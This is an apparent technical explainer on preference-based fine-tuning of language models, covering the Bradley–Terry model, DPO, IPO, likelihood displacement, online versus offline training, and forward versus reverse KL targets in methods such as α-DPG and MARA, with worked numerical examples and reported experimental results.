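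The formula that links rewards to comparisons in RLHF comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking from paired comparisons. With σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), the logistic function, it reads

P(y1 beats y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2))

Zeng and colleagues derive it by modelling a noisy judge who perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choice probabilities are exactly those above.

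The Bradley-Terry model is quite restrictive because it puts all responses on one scale. It therefore cannot represent cyclic preferences, where y1 usually beats y2, y2 usually beats y3, and y3 usually beats y1. If y1 beats y2 in 73.1% of comparisons and y2 beats y3 equally often, then y1 must beat y3 in 88.1%.

In the four-answer example, a correct answer's reward is 1 higher than a wrong one's, so it beats the wrong one 73.1% of the time. B and C each win half of their comparisons with each other, as do A and D.

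### Deriving the loss

The tilted distribution gives the best policy for a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues turn it round to give the reward for which a known policy is best. Taking logarithms of π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. The Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference:

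P(y1 beats y2) = σ( β log(π*(y1)/π0(y1)) − β log(π*(y2)/π0(y2)) )

DPO replaces π* with the policy π and maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices. If y_w won and y_l lost, the loss for the pair is

L = −log σ(u), where u = β log(π(y_w)/π0(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π0(y_l))

The quantity β log(π(y)/π0(y)) is the policy's implicit reward for y. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every Bradley–Terry reward can be written in this form, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as existing methods, including RLHF with PPO.

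### A likelihood of labels

DPO is a maximum-likelihood method, like supervised fine-tuning, but it fits the label that records which response won rather than the responses themselves. Suppose y1 beats y2 with probability q and the policy implies a probability σ(u). The average loss for the pair is then the entropy of the label plus the forward KL from the true label distribution (q, 1 − q) to the predicted one (σ(u), 1 − σ(u)). This loss does not depend on how often people write y1 or y2.

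For B against A, u is zero before training, so the policy gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred and the loss is 0.693 nats. Of this, 0.582 is the entropy of the 73.1% label and 0.111 is the forward KL, which reaches zero when u = 1. With β = 0.5, the odds of B against A must then grow by a factor of exp(2) = 7.39, from 0.75 to 5.54. The other pairs of one correct and one wrong answer require the same factor, and the even pairs keep their old ratios. The only distribution that meets these conditions is (0.095, 0.528, 0.352, 0.024), the tilted distribution for β = 0.5.

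Training has then reduced the forward KL from the labels to zero and raised the forward KL from the data, KL(p || π), from zero to 0.434 nats. DPO therefore does minimise a forward KL, but its optimum is no closer to the demonstrations than RLHF's.

### When the exact solution is out of reach

This result assumes enough comparisons to determine q, comparisons that cover all the responses, and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

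Coverage matters because the loss contains only the ratios within compared pairs. If raters only ever compare A and B, every policy with π(B)/π(A) = 5.54 minimises the loss, including one that gives D a probability of 0.99. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) construct a three-response case in which a related loss has infinitely many solutions for the same reason. With independent logits in the four-response example, gradient descent from π0 would leave the logits of C and D unchanged and reach probabilities of 0.117 for A, 0.646 for B, 0.158 for C and 0.079 for D. D, though wrong, would stay half as common as C. Neither policy would be optimal under the KL-penalised objective, because its penalty applies to whatever the policy produces.

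Raters needn't compare every pair, since comparing A with B, B with C and C with D is enough to determine all the ratios in the example. But no dataset can connect all the possible responses to a real prompt, so the result depends on how the network generalises.

The Bradley–Terry assumption can fail too. If raters prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, each 73.1% of the time, the best fit gives all three the same reward, and DPO leaves the ratios between their probabilities unchanged. RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that it has the same optimum as DPO even when the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided the best-fitting rewards are finite.

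### Preferences that always go one way

The best-fitting rewards are not finite when one response always wins. A gradient descent step on the DPO loss moves the parameters in the direction

β σ(−u) (∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l))

The difference in brackets raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The weight σ(−u) is the probability, under the policy's implicit rewards, that the loser is preferred, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly count for more. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weight.

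With independent logits, the step raises the winner's logit by βσ(−u), lowers the loser's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. When y1 wins with probability q, the average step in its logit is β(q − σ(u)). If q is below 1, the average step reaches zero when σ(u) = q. If q = 1, it stays positive for every finite u, so the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's grows without limit. A larger β changes only how quickly the ratio grows.

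A small dataset produces unanimous pairs even when the true preference is mild. If B beats A 73.1% of the time and three raters compare them, all three choose B 39% of the time. With one rater per pair, every pair is unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues simulated this with three actions, a uniform reference policy and one comparison of each pair. The results of the comparisons formed a consistent ranking. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO converged to always choosing the top action at every penalty weight they tried.

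They suggest that RLHF is less vulnerable because developers regularise the reward model. This makes it underfit, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. Having many similar prompts and limited training time also keeps a large language model from reaching the extreme, just as it limits memorisation in supervised fine-tuning.

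Their own remedy is Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO). It replaces the logistic loss with a squared one,

(u/β − 1/(2β))²

so that each comparison pulls the log-ratio of winner to loser towards a finite distance from its reference value. With unlimited data, its optimum is again a tilted distribution, but the reward is now a response's average win rate. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so this reward stays bounded and the KL penalty keeps its effect. For the four-answer example, the probability of a correct answer at the optimum is as follows:

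| Correct beats wrong | β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% of the time | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.613 |
| 73.1% of the time | 5 | 0.550 | 0.512 |
| always | 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 |
| always | 5 | 1 | 0.525 |

IPO's stability comes with a weaker response to the same labels, although a smaller β would compensate. In the 2024 paper, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues test IPO only in small simulations and leave tests on language models to future work. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between the probabilities of two responses without keeping either probability near its reference value.

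### Likelihood displacement

In the example with independent logits, a DPO step on a pair always makes the winner more probable, but in real models the winner often becomes less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss falls during training, but so does the average log-probability of the preferred responses. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser. If the winner's log-probability falls by 1 and the loser's by 3, u still rises. The probability that both lose goes to responses outside the pair.

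When responses share parameters, where the probability goes depends on the gradient. A language model converts the text so far into a vector h, and each token's logit is the inner product of h with that token's vector W. For one-token responses, the DPO gradient moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, the winner's vector minus the loser's. This raises the logit of every token whose vector points that way. When the winner and loser have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors share, and the difference may point towards tokens with unrelated or opposite meanings.

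For example, let the token vectors be (2, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−2, −1) for "Yes", and suppose we train the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (0, −1). Adding this difference to h leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the three probabilities start at 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, they become 0.65, 0.015 and 0.33. The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 16 to 43, so the loss falls, but the probability of "Yes" more than doubles.

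Razin and colleagues observed this in trained models. Each prompt was a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with in one token. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Preferred token and alternative | Probability of the preferred token | Among the tokens that gained |
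|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes (other spellings) |

The last row is harmless, although the fall is the largest, because the probability went to tokens with the same meaning.

For longer responses, the vectors h along each response matter as well. Razin and colleagues score the similarity of a pair with CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). They add up the vectors h along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in groups with low scores. Edit distance, which counts the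 changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect.

Their most worrying result is that safety training meant only to increase refusals reduced them. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to unsafe requests, and labelled refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so one refusal had to be labelled as dispreferred. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out requests.

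Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised log-likelihood term for the preferred responses, which directly penalises low probability on them, also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rates more. IPO did not remove displacement in Razin and colleagues' tests. They think that much of the displacement in ordinary use is benign, because DPO often improves general instruction-following. The risk is greatest when the data contain many pairs whose two responses mean nearly the same thing.

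### On-policy samples and negative gradients

DPO lowers the probability of losing responses, as policy-gradient methods do, but it learns from a fixed dataset, as supervised fine-tuning does. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of these two properties. They use "negative gradient" to mean an update that explicitly lowers the likelihood of some responses.

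| Method | Samples from the policy | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, REINFORCE with a baseline | yes | yes |
| DPO, IPO | no | yes |
| Repeated fine-tuning on the policy's best responses | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred responses in a dataset | no | no |

In experiments on small simulated problems and full-scale language models, methods with either property generally outperformed those with neither, and the two benefits were complementary. Both properties mattered most when high-reward responses were unlikely under the reference model. Supervised training worked well when the best responses were already likely.

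Tajwar and colleagues explain this by mode-seeking. Supervised objectives push up the likelihood of all the good responses, while on-policy reinforcement learning and some contrastive methods can quickly concentrate probability on a subset of them. Their explanation concerns how fast probability moves when data and computation are limited. They say that in theory all the methods share the same optimal policy, which is consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues' argument that the direction of KL need not change the optimum of a flexible model.

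But fine-tuning on preferred responses has a different optimum even in theory. If we draw pairs from p in the example and keep the winners, their distribution is (0.308, 0.369, 0.246, 0.077), and a perfect supervised fit reproduces it. The fitted model is correct 62% of the time, against 88% for DPO with β = 0.5. In general, an answer's share among the winners is twice its probability times its win rate, so one round of this training can at most double its probability. A good response with probability 0.001 under the reference model would reach at most 0.002. This limit alone would make supervised training look weak in the cases where Tajwar and colleagues found negative gradients most useful.

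Later work has challenged parts of their account. Razin and colleagues cite it as attributing likelihood displacement to limited model capacity and to training on many examples, but they observed displacement even when training on a single prompt with one-token responses. The benefit of on-policy sampling has also needed a better explanation, because the new samples add no human judgments.

### Why online training still does better

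RLHF fits a reward model by minimising the forward KL from the labels, then fits a policy by minimising the reverse KL to the tilted distribution for that reward. The reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than its training labels, and sampling from the policy adds none. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and offline maximum likelihood give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and optimisation is exact. With a reference model, the result is the DPO solution, provided the policy can represent it.

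Their experiments contradict this prediction. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used the DPO loss for both offline and online training, with the same hyperparameters, so that only the data differed. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same human preferences, and paired the best with the worst. Online training from the supervised model beat offline DPO by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, across different amounts of preference data. An online round, which needed no new human labels, also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO.

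Swamy and colleagues then looked for evidence against several explanations:

- **Better regularisation.** The gap appeared although both versions used the same regulariser. In earlier studies, adding a reverse KL penalty to DPO did not fully close it.
- **Easier optimisation with more samples.** Nearly tripling the set of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate.
- **More varied data for the reward model.** The online round still helped when all the preference data came from a single supervised model.
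- **Better generalisation to unfamiliar responses.** Separate reward models did select better summaries from new samples. However, they also predicted held-out preferences better on familiar data, which this explanation leaves unexplained.

One proposed explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn a good reward model from fewer comparisons than it would need for a good policy, even with the same architecture. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

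DPO is difficult because it must learn probabilities for individual tokens. Suppose again that A and B share a first token, and C and D share another. A reward model only has to score four complete answers. The policy must also learn that the probability of the first token of A and B should fall from 0.70 to 0.62, which depends on the rewards of every answer that could follow. DPO has to learn such probabilities from the labels, whereas in RLHF the reinforcement learning stage works them out. In the experiments, replacing the separate reward model with one built from token log-probabilities lowered its accuracy on held-out preferences, and adding DPO's reference model lowered it further.

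If this explanation is right, online training should have no advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. They also tried ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with one particular human summary. Computing that score requires knowing that summary, so judging is no easier than writing. Online training gave no improvement in this test.

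Both results fit the hypothesis, but they could have other explanations. A dataset covers the plausible two-word summaries much better than the long ones, and a learned reward model may simply predict ROUGE-L badly. The gain from online training could also come from its labels, which are more extreme than human ones. They compare the best of 25 samples with the worst, and the reward model always ranks a given pair the same way, whereas human annotators can disagree. At the same β, such labels move the policy further from its reference. However, the online round also improved an estimate of the objective that combines fit to the preference data with the KL penalty, and equally extreme labels brought little or no benefit in the two special tasks, which both count against this explanation. All of the evidence is from summarisation, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they failed to falsify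 their hypothesis.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Even a policy that fits the labels perfectly will be narrow if the labels favour narrow text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that they do, because annotators systematically prefer typical text. It links this bias to findings in cognitive psychology that people like the familiar, and reports that the bias appears in preference datasets. While some explanations attribute mode collapse to the algorithm, the paper argues that this bias in the data plays a central role.

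A slight bias in raters' choices could have a large effect. Suppose that B and C are equally good, but raters choose B 52.5% of the time because it is more common under the reference model. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is then 0.1, which, as calculated earlier, nearly triples the ratio of B to C when β = 0.1. If the bias adds α log π0(y) to every response's reward, the tilted distribution contains π0 raised to the power 1 + α/β, which sharpens the reference model in the same way as a low sampling temperature. RLHF and DPO inherit the bias equally, since both fit the same labels.

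This gives a concrete reason why equally good answers would get different rewards, and it means better optimisation would not restore the lost variety. It doesn't show how much of the narrowing in deployed models comes from raters. Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model without preference labels, and policy gradients can do so even when rewards are equal. *PRISM* (2026) reports that post-trained models still concentrate on a few familiar kinds of response, and attributes this partly to training data and learned weights, not only to decoding.

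To recover variety, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks the model to state a probability distribution over responses instead of giving one response. In a later comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking GPT-4o to generate all possible answers to simple questions covered 92.8% of the valid answers within 100 answers, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized-sampling prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. The comparison suggests that the prompt is not the best way to recover variety, but it does not test whether raters favour familiar text.

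## Training on correct answers only: forward and reverse KL to one target

In the methods so far, the target distribution follows from a dataset, a reward or a set of comparisons. With an automatic checker, developers can also choose the target first. The obvious candidate is the filtered model, which keeps only the reference model's correct answers, in their old proportions:

F(y) = π0(y) / J0 if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

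J0 is the reference model's accuracy. In the four-answer example it is 0.5, so F = (0, 0.60, 0.40, 0).

Researchers have trained models towards F with forward KL and with divergences between forward and reverse KL. Because the target stays the same, their results help show how much of the loss of variety in training depends on the divergence.

### The closest distribution that is always correct

Suppose a policy q gives only correct answers. For each of those answers π0(y) = J0 F(y), and therefore

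KL(q || π0) = KL(q || F) + log(1/J0)

The second term is the same for every such policy, and the first is zero only when q equals F. The filtered model is therefore the closest fully correct distribution to the reference model, with a KL divergence of −log 0.5 = 0.693 nats. Splitting the probability evenly between B and C would give 0.714 nats, and always answering B would give 1.204. The minimum divergence is higher on hard prompts. It is 4.6 nats if the reference model succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

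The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the tilted distribution, and Dymetman proves that this approaches F as β shrinks. The forward KL from F to the tilted distribution is 0.127 nats at β = 0.5 and 0.00005 at β = 0.1. How small β needs to be depends on the reference model. For an optimum that is 90% accurate, β must be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman therefore recommends that developers choose the accuracy they want, estimate the reference model's accuracy, J0, and calculate β from the two.

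### Why reverse KL cannot use this target

Reverse KL to F is infinite for any policy that can give a wrong answer, because F gives wrong answers a probability of zero. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so this applies to every language model. The divergence is therefore infinite both for a model that errs once in a million attempts and for one that errs every time, so it has no gradient to train on.

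Forward KL to F is finite as long as the policy gives each correct answer some probability. Let J be the policy's accuracy and π_c its distribution over correct answers, rescaled to sum to 1. Then

KL(F || π) = −log J + KL(F || π_c)

The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises wrong proportions among the correct answers. The reference model has the right proportions, so its second term is zero and its forward KL is −log 0.5 = 0.693 nats. The narrow policy (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01) is correct 98% of the time, but its forward KL is 1.187 nats, almost all of it because the policy rarely answers C. By forward KL, the untrained reference model, which is correct half the time, is therefore closer to the filtered model than the narrow policy is.

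Occasional errors also add little to forward KL. Reducing the error rate from 5% to 1% lowers it by only 0.041 nats. If a model can't match F exactly, we should therefore expect training with forward KL to sacrifice some accuracy to preserve variety.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The simplest way to minimise KL(F || π) is to collect samples from F and apply the ordinary supervised loss. Developers draw several responses to each prompt from the reference model, discard those that the checker rejects, and fine-tune on the rest. STaR and RAFT are well-known methods of this kind. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that this minimises forward KL to the filtered model. The gradient descent direction is

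Σ F(y) ∇log π(y) = (1/J0) Σ π0(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

The right-hand side averages over the reference model's samples, with wrong answers given zero weight. In the example, removing the wrong answers from a thousand samples would leave about 300 copies of B and 200 of C. A model that fit these perfectly would assign the four answers probabilities (0, 0.60, 0.40, 0).

Fine-tuning on filtered samples can use the same training code as fine-tuning on human demonstrations from p, but it gives a model that is always right instead of one that is right half the time. The forward KL from F falls to zero, while the forward KL from p, KL(p || π), becomes infinite because the model no longer produces A or D. A supervised loss therefore implies imitation of human data only if people supplied the examples. Some human influence remains here, since B is still one and a half times as common as C, a ratio the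 reference model learned from p.

In practice, the method has a few complications:

- **Uneven weight across prompts.** Suppose developers draw 100 samples per prompt and keep every correct one. A prompt that the model solves half the time supplies 50 training examples, while one that it solves once in a hundred attempts supplies one. The target for each prompt is still F, but the easy prompt has 50 times the weight in the loss, unless developers cap the number of examples.
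- **Small samples.** If only five correct samples survive for the example prompt, all five are B about 8% of the time. The supervised loss then lowers the probability of C along with the wrong answers. Another round that samples from the resulting model would rarely find C again.
- **Wasted samples.** The reference model generates all the data, so hard prompts need many attempts however much the policy has improved.

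Kruszewski and colleagues make the last two points when they compare this method with one that samples from the policy as it improves.

### Distributional policy gradients

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, trained language models towards a filtered target in this second way. Their filter could be a simple requirement on the text, such as that it contain the word "amazing". They used a distributional policy gradient, which samples from the policy and corrects for the fact that the samples do not come from F:

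−∇KL(F || π) = Σ π(y) ( F(y)/π(y) − 1 ) ∇log π(y)

This has the form of a policy gradient with F(y)/π(y) − 1 in place of the advantage. A wrong answer always gets −1. A correct answer gets a positive value if the policy produces it less often than F does, and a negative value if it produces it more often. The average step in the logit of y is F(y) − π(y), which is the supervised step with F in place of p.

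At the start of training in the example, this step is (−0.4, +0.3, +0.2, −0.1), which is exactly twice the step from the reward alone. The two methods separate once the policy favours B too strongly:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Average step, reward alone | −0.045 | +0.075 | +0.015 | −0.045 |
| Average step, distributional policy gradient | −0.05 | −0.15 | +0.25 | −0.05 |

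The reward gradient raises B further, while the distributional gradient lowers B and raises C. This correction resembles the inverse probability scaling of Sinha and colleagues, but their method aims for equal shares of B and C because it does not multiply by π0(y).

Calculating F(y) requires the reference model's accuracy J0 on each prompt. Averaging π0(y)r(y)/π(y) over the policy's samples estimates J0. Kruszewski and colleagues used only four responses per prompt for this estimate, and found no clear advantage in calculating J0 beforehand from 128 samples of the reference model.

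The ratio F(y)/π(y) can be very large for a correct answer that the policy has almost stopped producing, so the gradient can be noisy. Khalifa and colleagues drew their samples from a separate copy of the policy, which they updated only when the policy's estimated divergence from the target had fallen. Instead of storing a copy, Kruszewski and colleagues set a maximum of 10 on the value that replaces the advantage. This cap has no effect when the policy is close to the target, because the ratio is then near 1 for every correct answer.

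### The α-divergences

Kruszewski and colleagues extended this method to a family of divergences with a parameter α:

D_α(π, F) = ( 1 − Σ π(y)^α F(y)^(1−α) ) / ( α(1−α) )

As α approaches 0, this divergence becomes the forward KL, KL(F || π), and as α approaches 1, it becomes the reverse KL, KL(π || F). It is finite for every α below 1, even if the policy makes errors, so developers can set α as close to 1 as they like.

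The table compares the reference model with the narrow policy from above:

| α | Reference model (50% correct) | Narrow policy (98% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | 0.693 | 1.187 |
| 0.25 | 0.849 | 0.877 |
| 0.5 | 1.172 | 0.695 |
| 0.9 | 5.157 | 0.678 |
| 1 (reverse KL) | infinite | infinite |

Just above α = 0.25 the narrow policy becomes the closer of the two. Kruszewski and colleagues explain the reversal by splitting the divergence into two parts:

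D_α(π, F) = (1 − J^α) / (α(1−α)) + J^α D_α(π_c, F)

The first part depends only on accuracy, J, and the second mostly on the proportions of the correct answers. When α is close to 1, the first part is roughly (1 − J)/(1 − α). An error rate of 5% then makes the first part about 50 at α = 0.999, compared with 0.05 under forward KL. Minimising reverse KL is therefore almost the same as maximising expected reward.

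The α-DPG training method shows the same transition. It replaces the advantage with (F(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, with the same cap, and then subtracts the average of this value over the other responses to the prompt. Before that subtraction, for the policy (0.05, 0.75, 0.15, 0.05), B gets −0.20 and C gets +1.67 at α = 0, and they get −0.11 and +0.63 at α = 0.5. At α = 0.999 both are within 0.001 of zero and every wrong answer still gets −1, so correct answers all count the same, as they do when training on the reward alone.

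### Theorem proving in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on formal mathematics in Lean, a proof assistant that checks proofs written in its own language. A theorem needs only one valid proof, so a model that tries many different approaches can be more useful than one that keeps repeating the same one.

The experiments started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised training on Lean code. They used 10,000 solvable problems from the Lean Workbook dataset, 200 of which were kept as a test set. A response earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted its proof and 0 otherwise. Each run had 200 steps of 512 responses. Most of the baselines were policy-gradient methods without a KL penalty, including a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Three other baselines were meant to preserve variety: GRPO with a strong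 KL penalty, GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs, and a method that directly optimises success over several attempts.

The last column below is the entropy of the earlier theorems and lemmas that each model's proofs used.

| Training | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved in 256 attempts (%) | Entropy of lemmas used (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| Optimising several attempts | 55.9 | 87.5 | 4.27 |
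| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2 | 83.5 | 2.69 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

Raising α generally improves success on the first attempt but reduces success over many attempts. At α = 0.999, the results were close to those of GRPO without a penalty, as the theory predicts. At α = 0.25, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method in the comparison, and it still outperformed the starting model on the first attempt.

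Some of these differences are small. On the 200 test problems, the model trained with α = 0.25 solves four more than the starting model and two more than the method that optimises several attempts. It solves fifteen more than unpenalised GRPO, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

Kruszewski and colleagues also sorted the problems by how often each model solved them. The models trained with GRPO and with α = 0.999 found many medium-difficulty problems easy, but failed to solve others that the starting model could solve. The model trained with α = 0.25 failed on only three such problems. For one problem, they inspected 16 responses from each model, and the GRPO model's responses all contained the same proof.

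The paper concludes that the filtered model is a sound target and that the policy's answers lose variety because of the divergence used to approximate that target. As β shrinks, the reward dominates the gradient of the reverse KL, and the policy concentrates on a few correct answers even though the target includes all of them.

Their results complicate this account. A model that matched F would solve, on its first attempt, every problem the starting model can solve, so there would be no trade-off between one attempt and many, whichever divergence training used. The best model solved 72.2% of the problems on its first attempt, while the starting model could solve at least 86.5%. All of the models are therefore far from the target, at least on these held-out problems, and they miss it in different ways.

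The other complication is GRPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.1. For a problem that the starting model solves 55% of the time, the optimum under this penalty is more than 99.99% correct, which makes it almost the same distribution as F. Yet the run ended within two test problems of forward KL at 256 attempts and about one percentage point below it at the first. If reverse KL to a nearly identical target gives nearly identical results, direction alone cannot explain the loss of variety under unpenalised GRPO. (The comparison would say less about reverse KL if this run used GRPO's customary k3 loss, whose gradient belongs to the swapped penalty.)

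Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from one task and one starting model, and that α-DPG is unstable without the cap when α is 0.5 or lower. They add that weaker adherence to the checker does little harm in theorem proving but could matter more if the checker enforced a safety policy.

### When the model cannot represent the target

Dymetman, also an author of the Lean paper, offers a more specific explanation. A language model writes one token at a time, and matching F can require it to coordinate tokens that are far apart. Memorising a single correct answer is much easier. If the model cannot match F, the best policy available under a small β may give very few different answers.

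This happens because accuracy dominates the penalised objective when β is small. In one of Dymetman's examples with five possible answers, one policy is 93% correct and keeps nearly the same proportions as F. Another is 98% correct but gives a single answer 88% of the time. Below β = 0.064, the concentrated policy scores higher because its 5 extra percentage points of accuracy outweigh its larger penalty. F would score higher than both if the model could represent it.

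He then built an example small enough to calculate exactly. The vocabulary is 0, 1 and 2, and every sequence is three tokens long, so there are 27 sequences. The checker accepts the nine in which the first and last tokens match. The reference model, with randomly chosen probabilities, is right about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. It chooses the third token without access to the first, so it cannot represent the filtered model.

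Dymetman maximised the KL-penalised reward by gradient ascent for several values of β:

| 1/β | Entropy (nats) | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

At 1/β = 5, three sequences hold 97% of the probability, and in each the model only has to copy the previous token. From 1/β = 10 onwards, one sequence has nearly all of the probability. The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats and gives the six other valid sequences a combined probability of about 49%.

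Dymetman measured the failure with total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The collapsed policy ended at a distance of 0.67 from F, although a bigram model could reach 0.37. Eight random reference models gave the same pattern.

However, the bigram policy with the lowest forward KL from F produces valid sequences only 39% of the time, barely better than the reference model. It keeps the variety but gives up almost all of the possible gain in accuracy. Someone who wants correct answers might reasonably prefer the three copying sequences.

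The limits of the bigram model do not fully explain the collapse either. They explain the fall from nine sequences to three, because a bigram policy can be always correct only if the middle token determines the first and last tokens, which allows at most one valid sequence for each of the three middle tokens. Among always-correct bigram policies, the KL penalty is lowest for one that keeps three sequences in the reference model's proportions. A policy that keeps only 000 is no more accurate and has a larger penalty, so the fall from three to one happened because gradient ascent did not find the best bigram policy.

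Dymetman found more direct evidence of this when he let the third token depend on both earlier ones. That policy can represent F exactly, yet gradient ascent from the reference model still collapsed when β was small. The strong early pull towards accuracy moved the policy close to a single sequence before it could approach F. Starting from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. He calls the failure to reach F an optimisation gap, as distinct from the gap that arises when a model is too limited to represent F.

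### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that training can lose variety even when it reaches its target perfectly. Dividing the tilted probability of one answer by that of another cancels the normalising constant Z and leaves

π*(y1) / π*(y2) = ( π0(y1) / π0(y2) ) × exp( (r(y1) − r(y2)) / β )

Small differences in reward therefore have very large effects when β is small. At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward one by exp(10), or about 22,000. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the factor is about 3 × 10^43. With a learned reward model and a weak penalty, the target distribution puts nearly all its probability on a single response.

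The optimal policy keeps the reference model's probability ratio between answers with equal rewards, whatever the penalty weight β. If the reference model gives one correct answer a thousand times as often as another, the optimal policy does too. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this also holds when the penalty is KL(π0 || π).

When one answer has a higher reward than another but a lower probability under π0, β determines which of the two the trained policy favours. In one simulation, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at β = 0.132. The trained policy favoured the common answer at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10, as predicted.

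GX-Chen and colleagues disagree with Kruszewski and colleagues partly over what variety means. Kruszewski and colleagues want to keep the variety of the reference model, which the filtered model does by construction. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. By that definition, the filtered model itself is not multimodal whenever the reference model strongly favours one correct answer.

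### Equalising the correct answers

To obtain such a distribution, GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward and leave the rest of the algorithm alone. In each batch, their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes the responses whose reward reaches a threshold and picks the one that is most probable under π0 as an anchor, z. Every other response y above the threshold gets the reward

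r(z) + β ( log π0(z) − log π0(y) )

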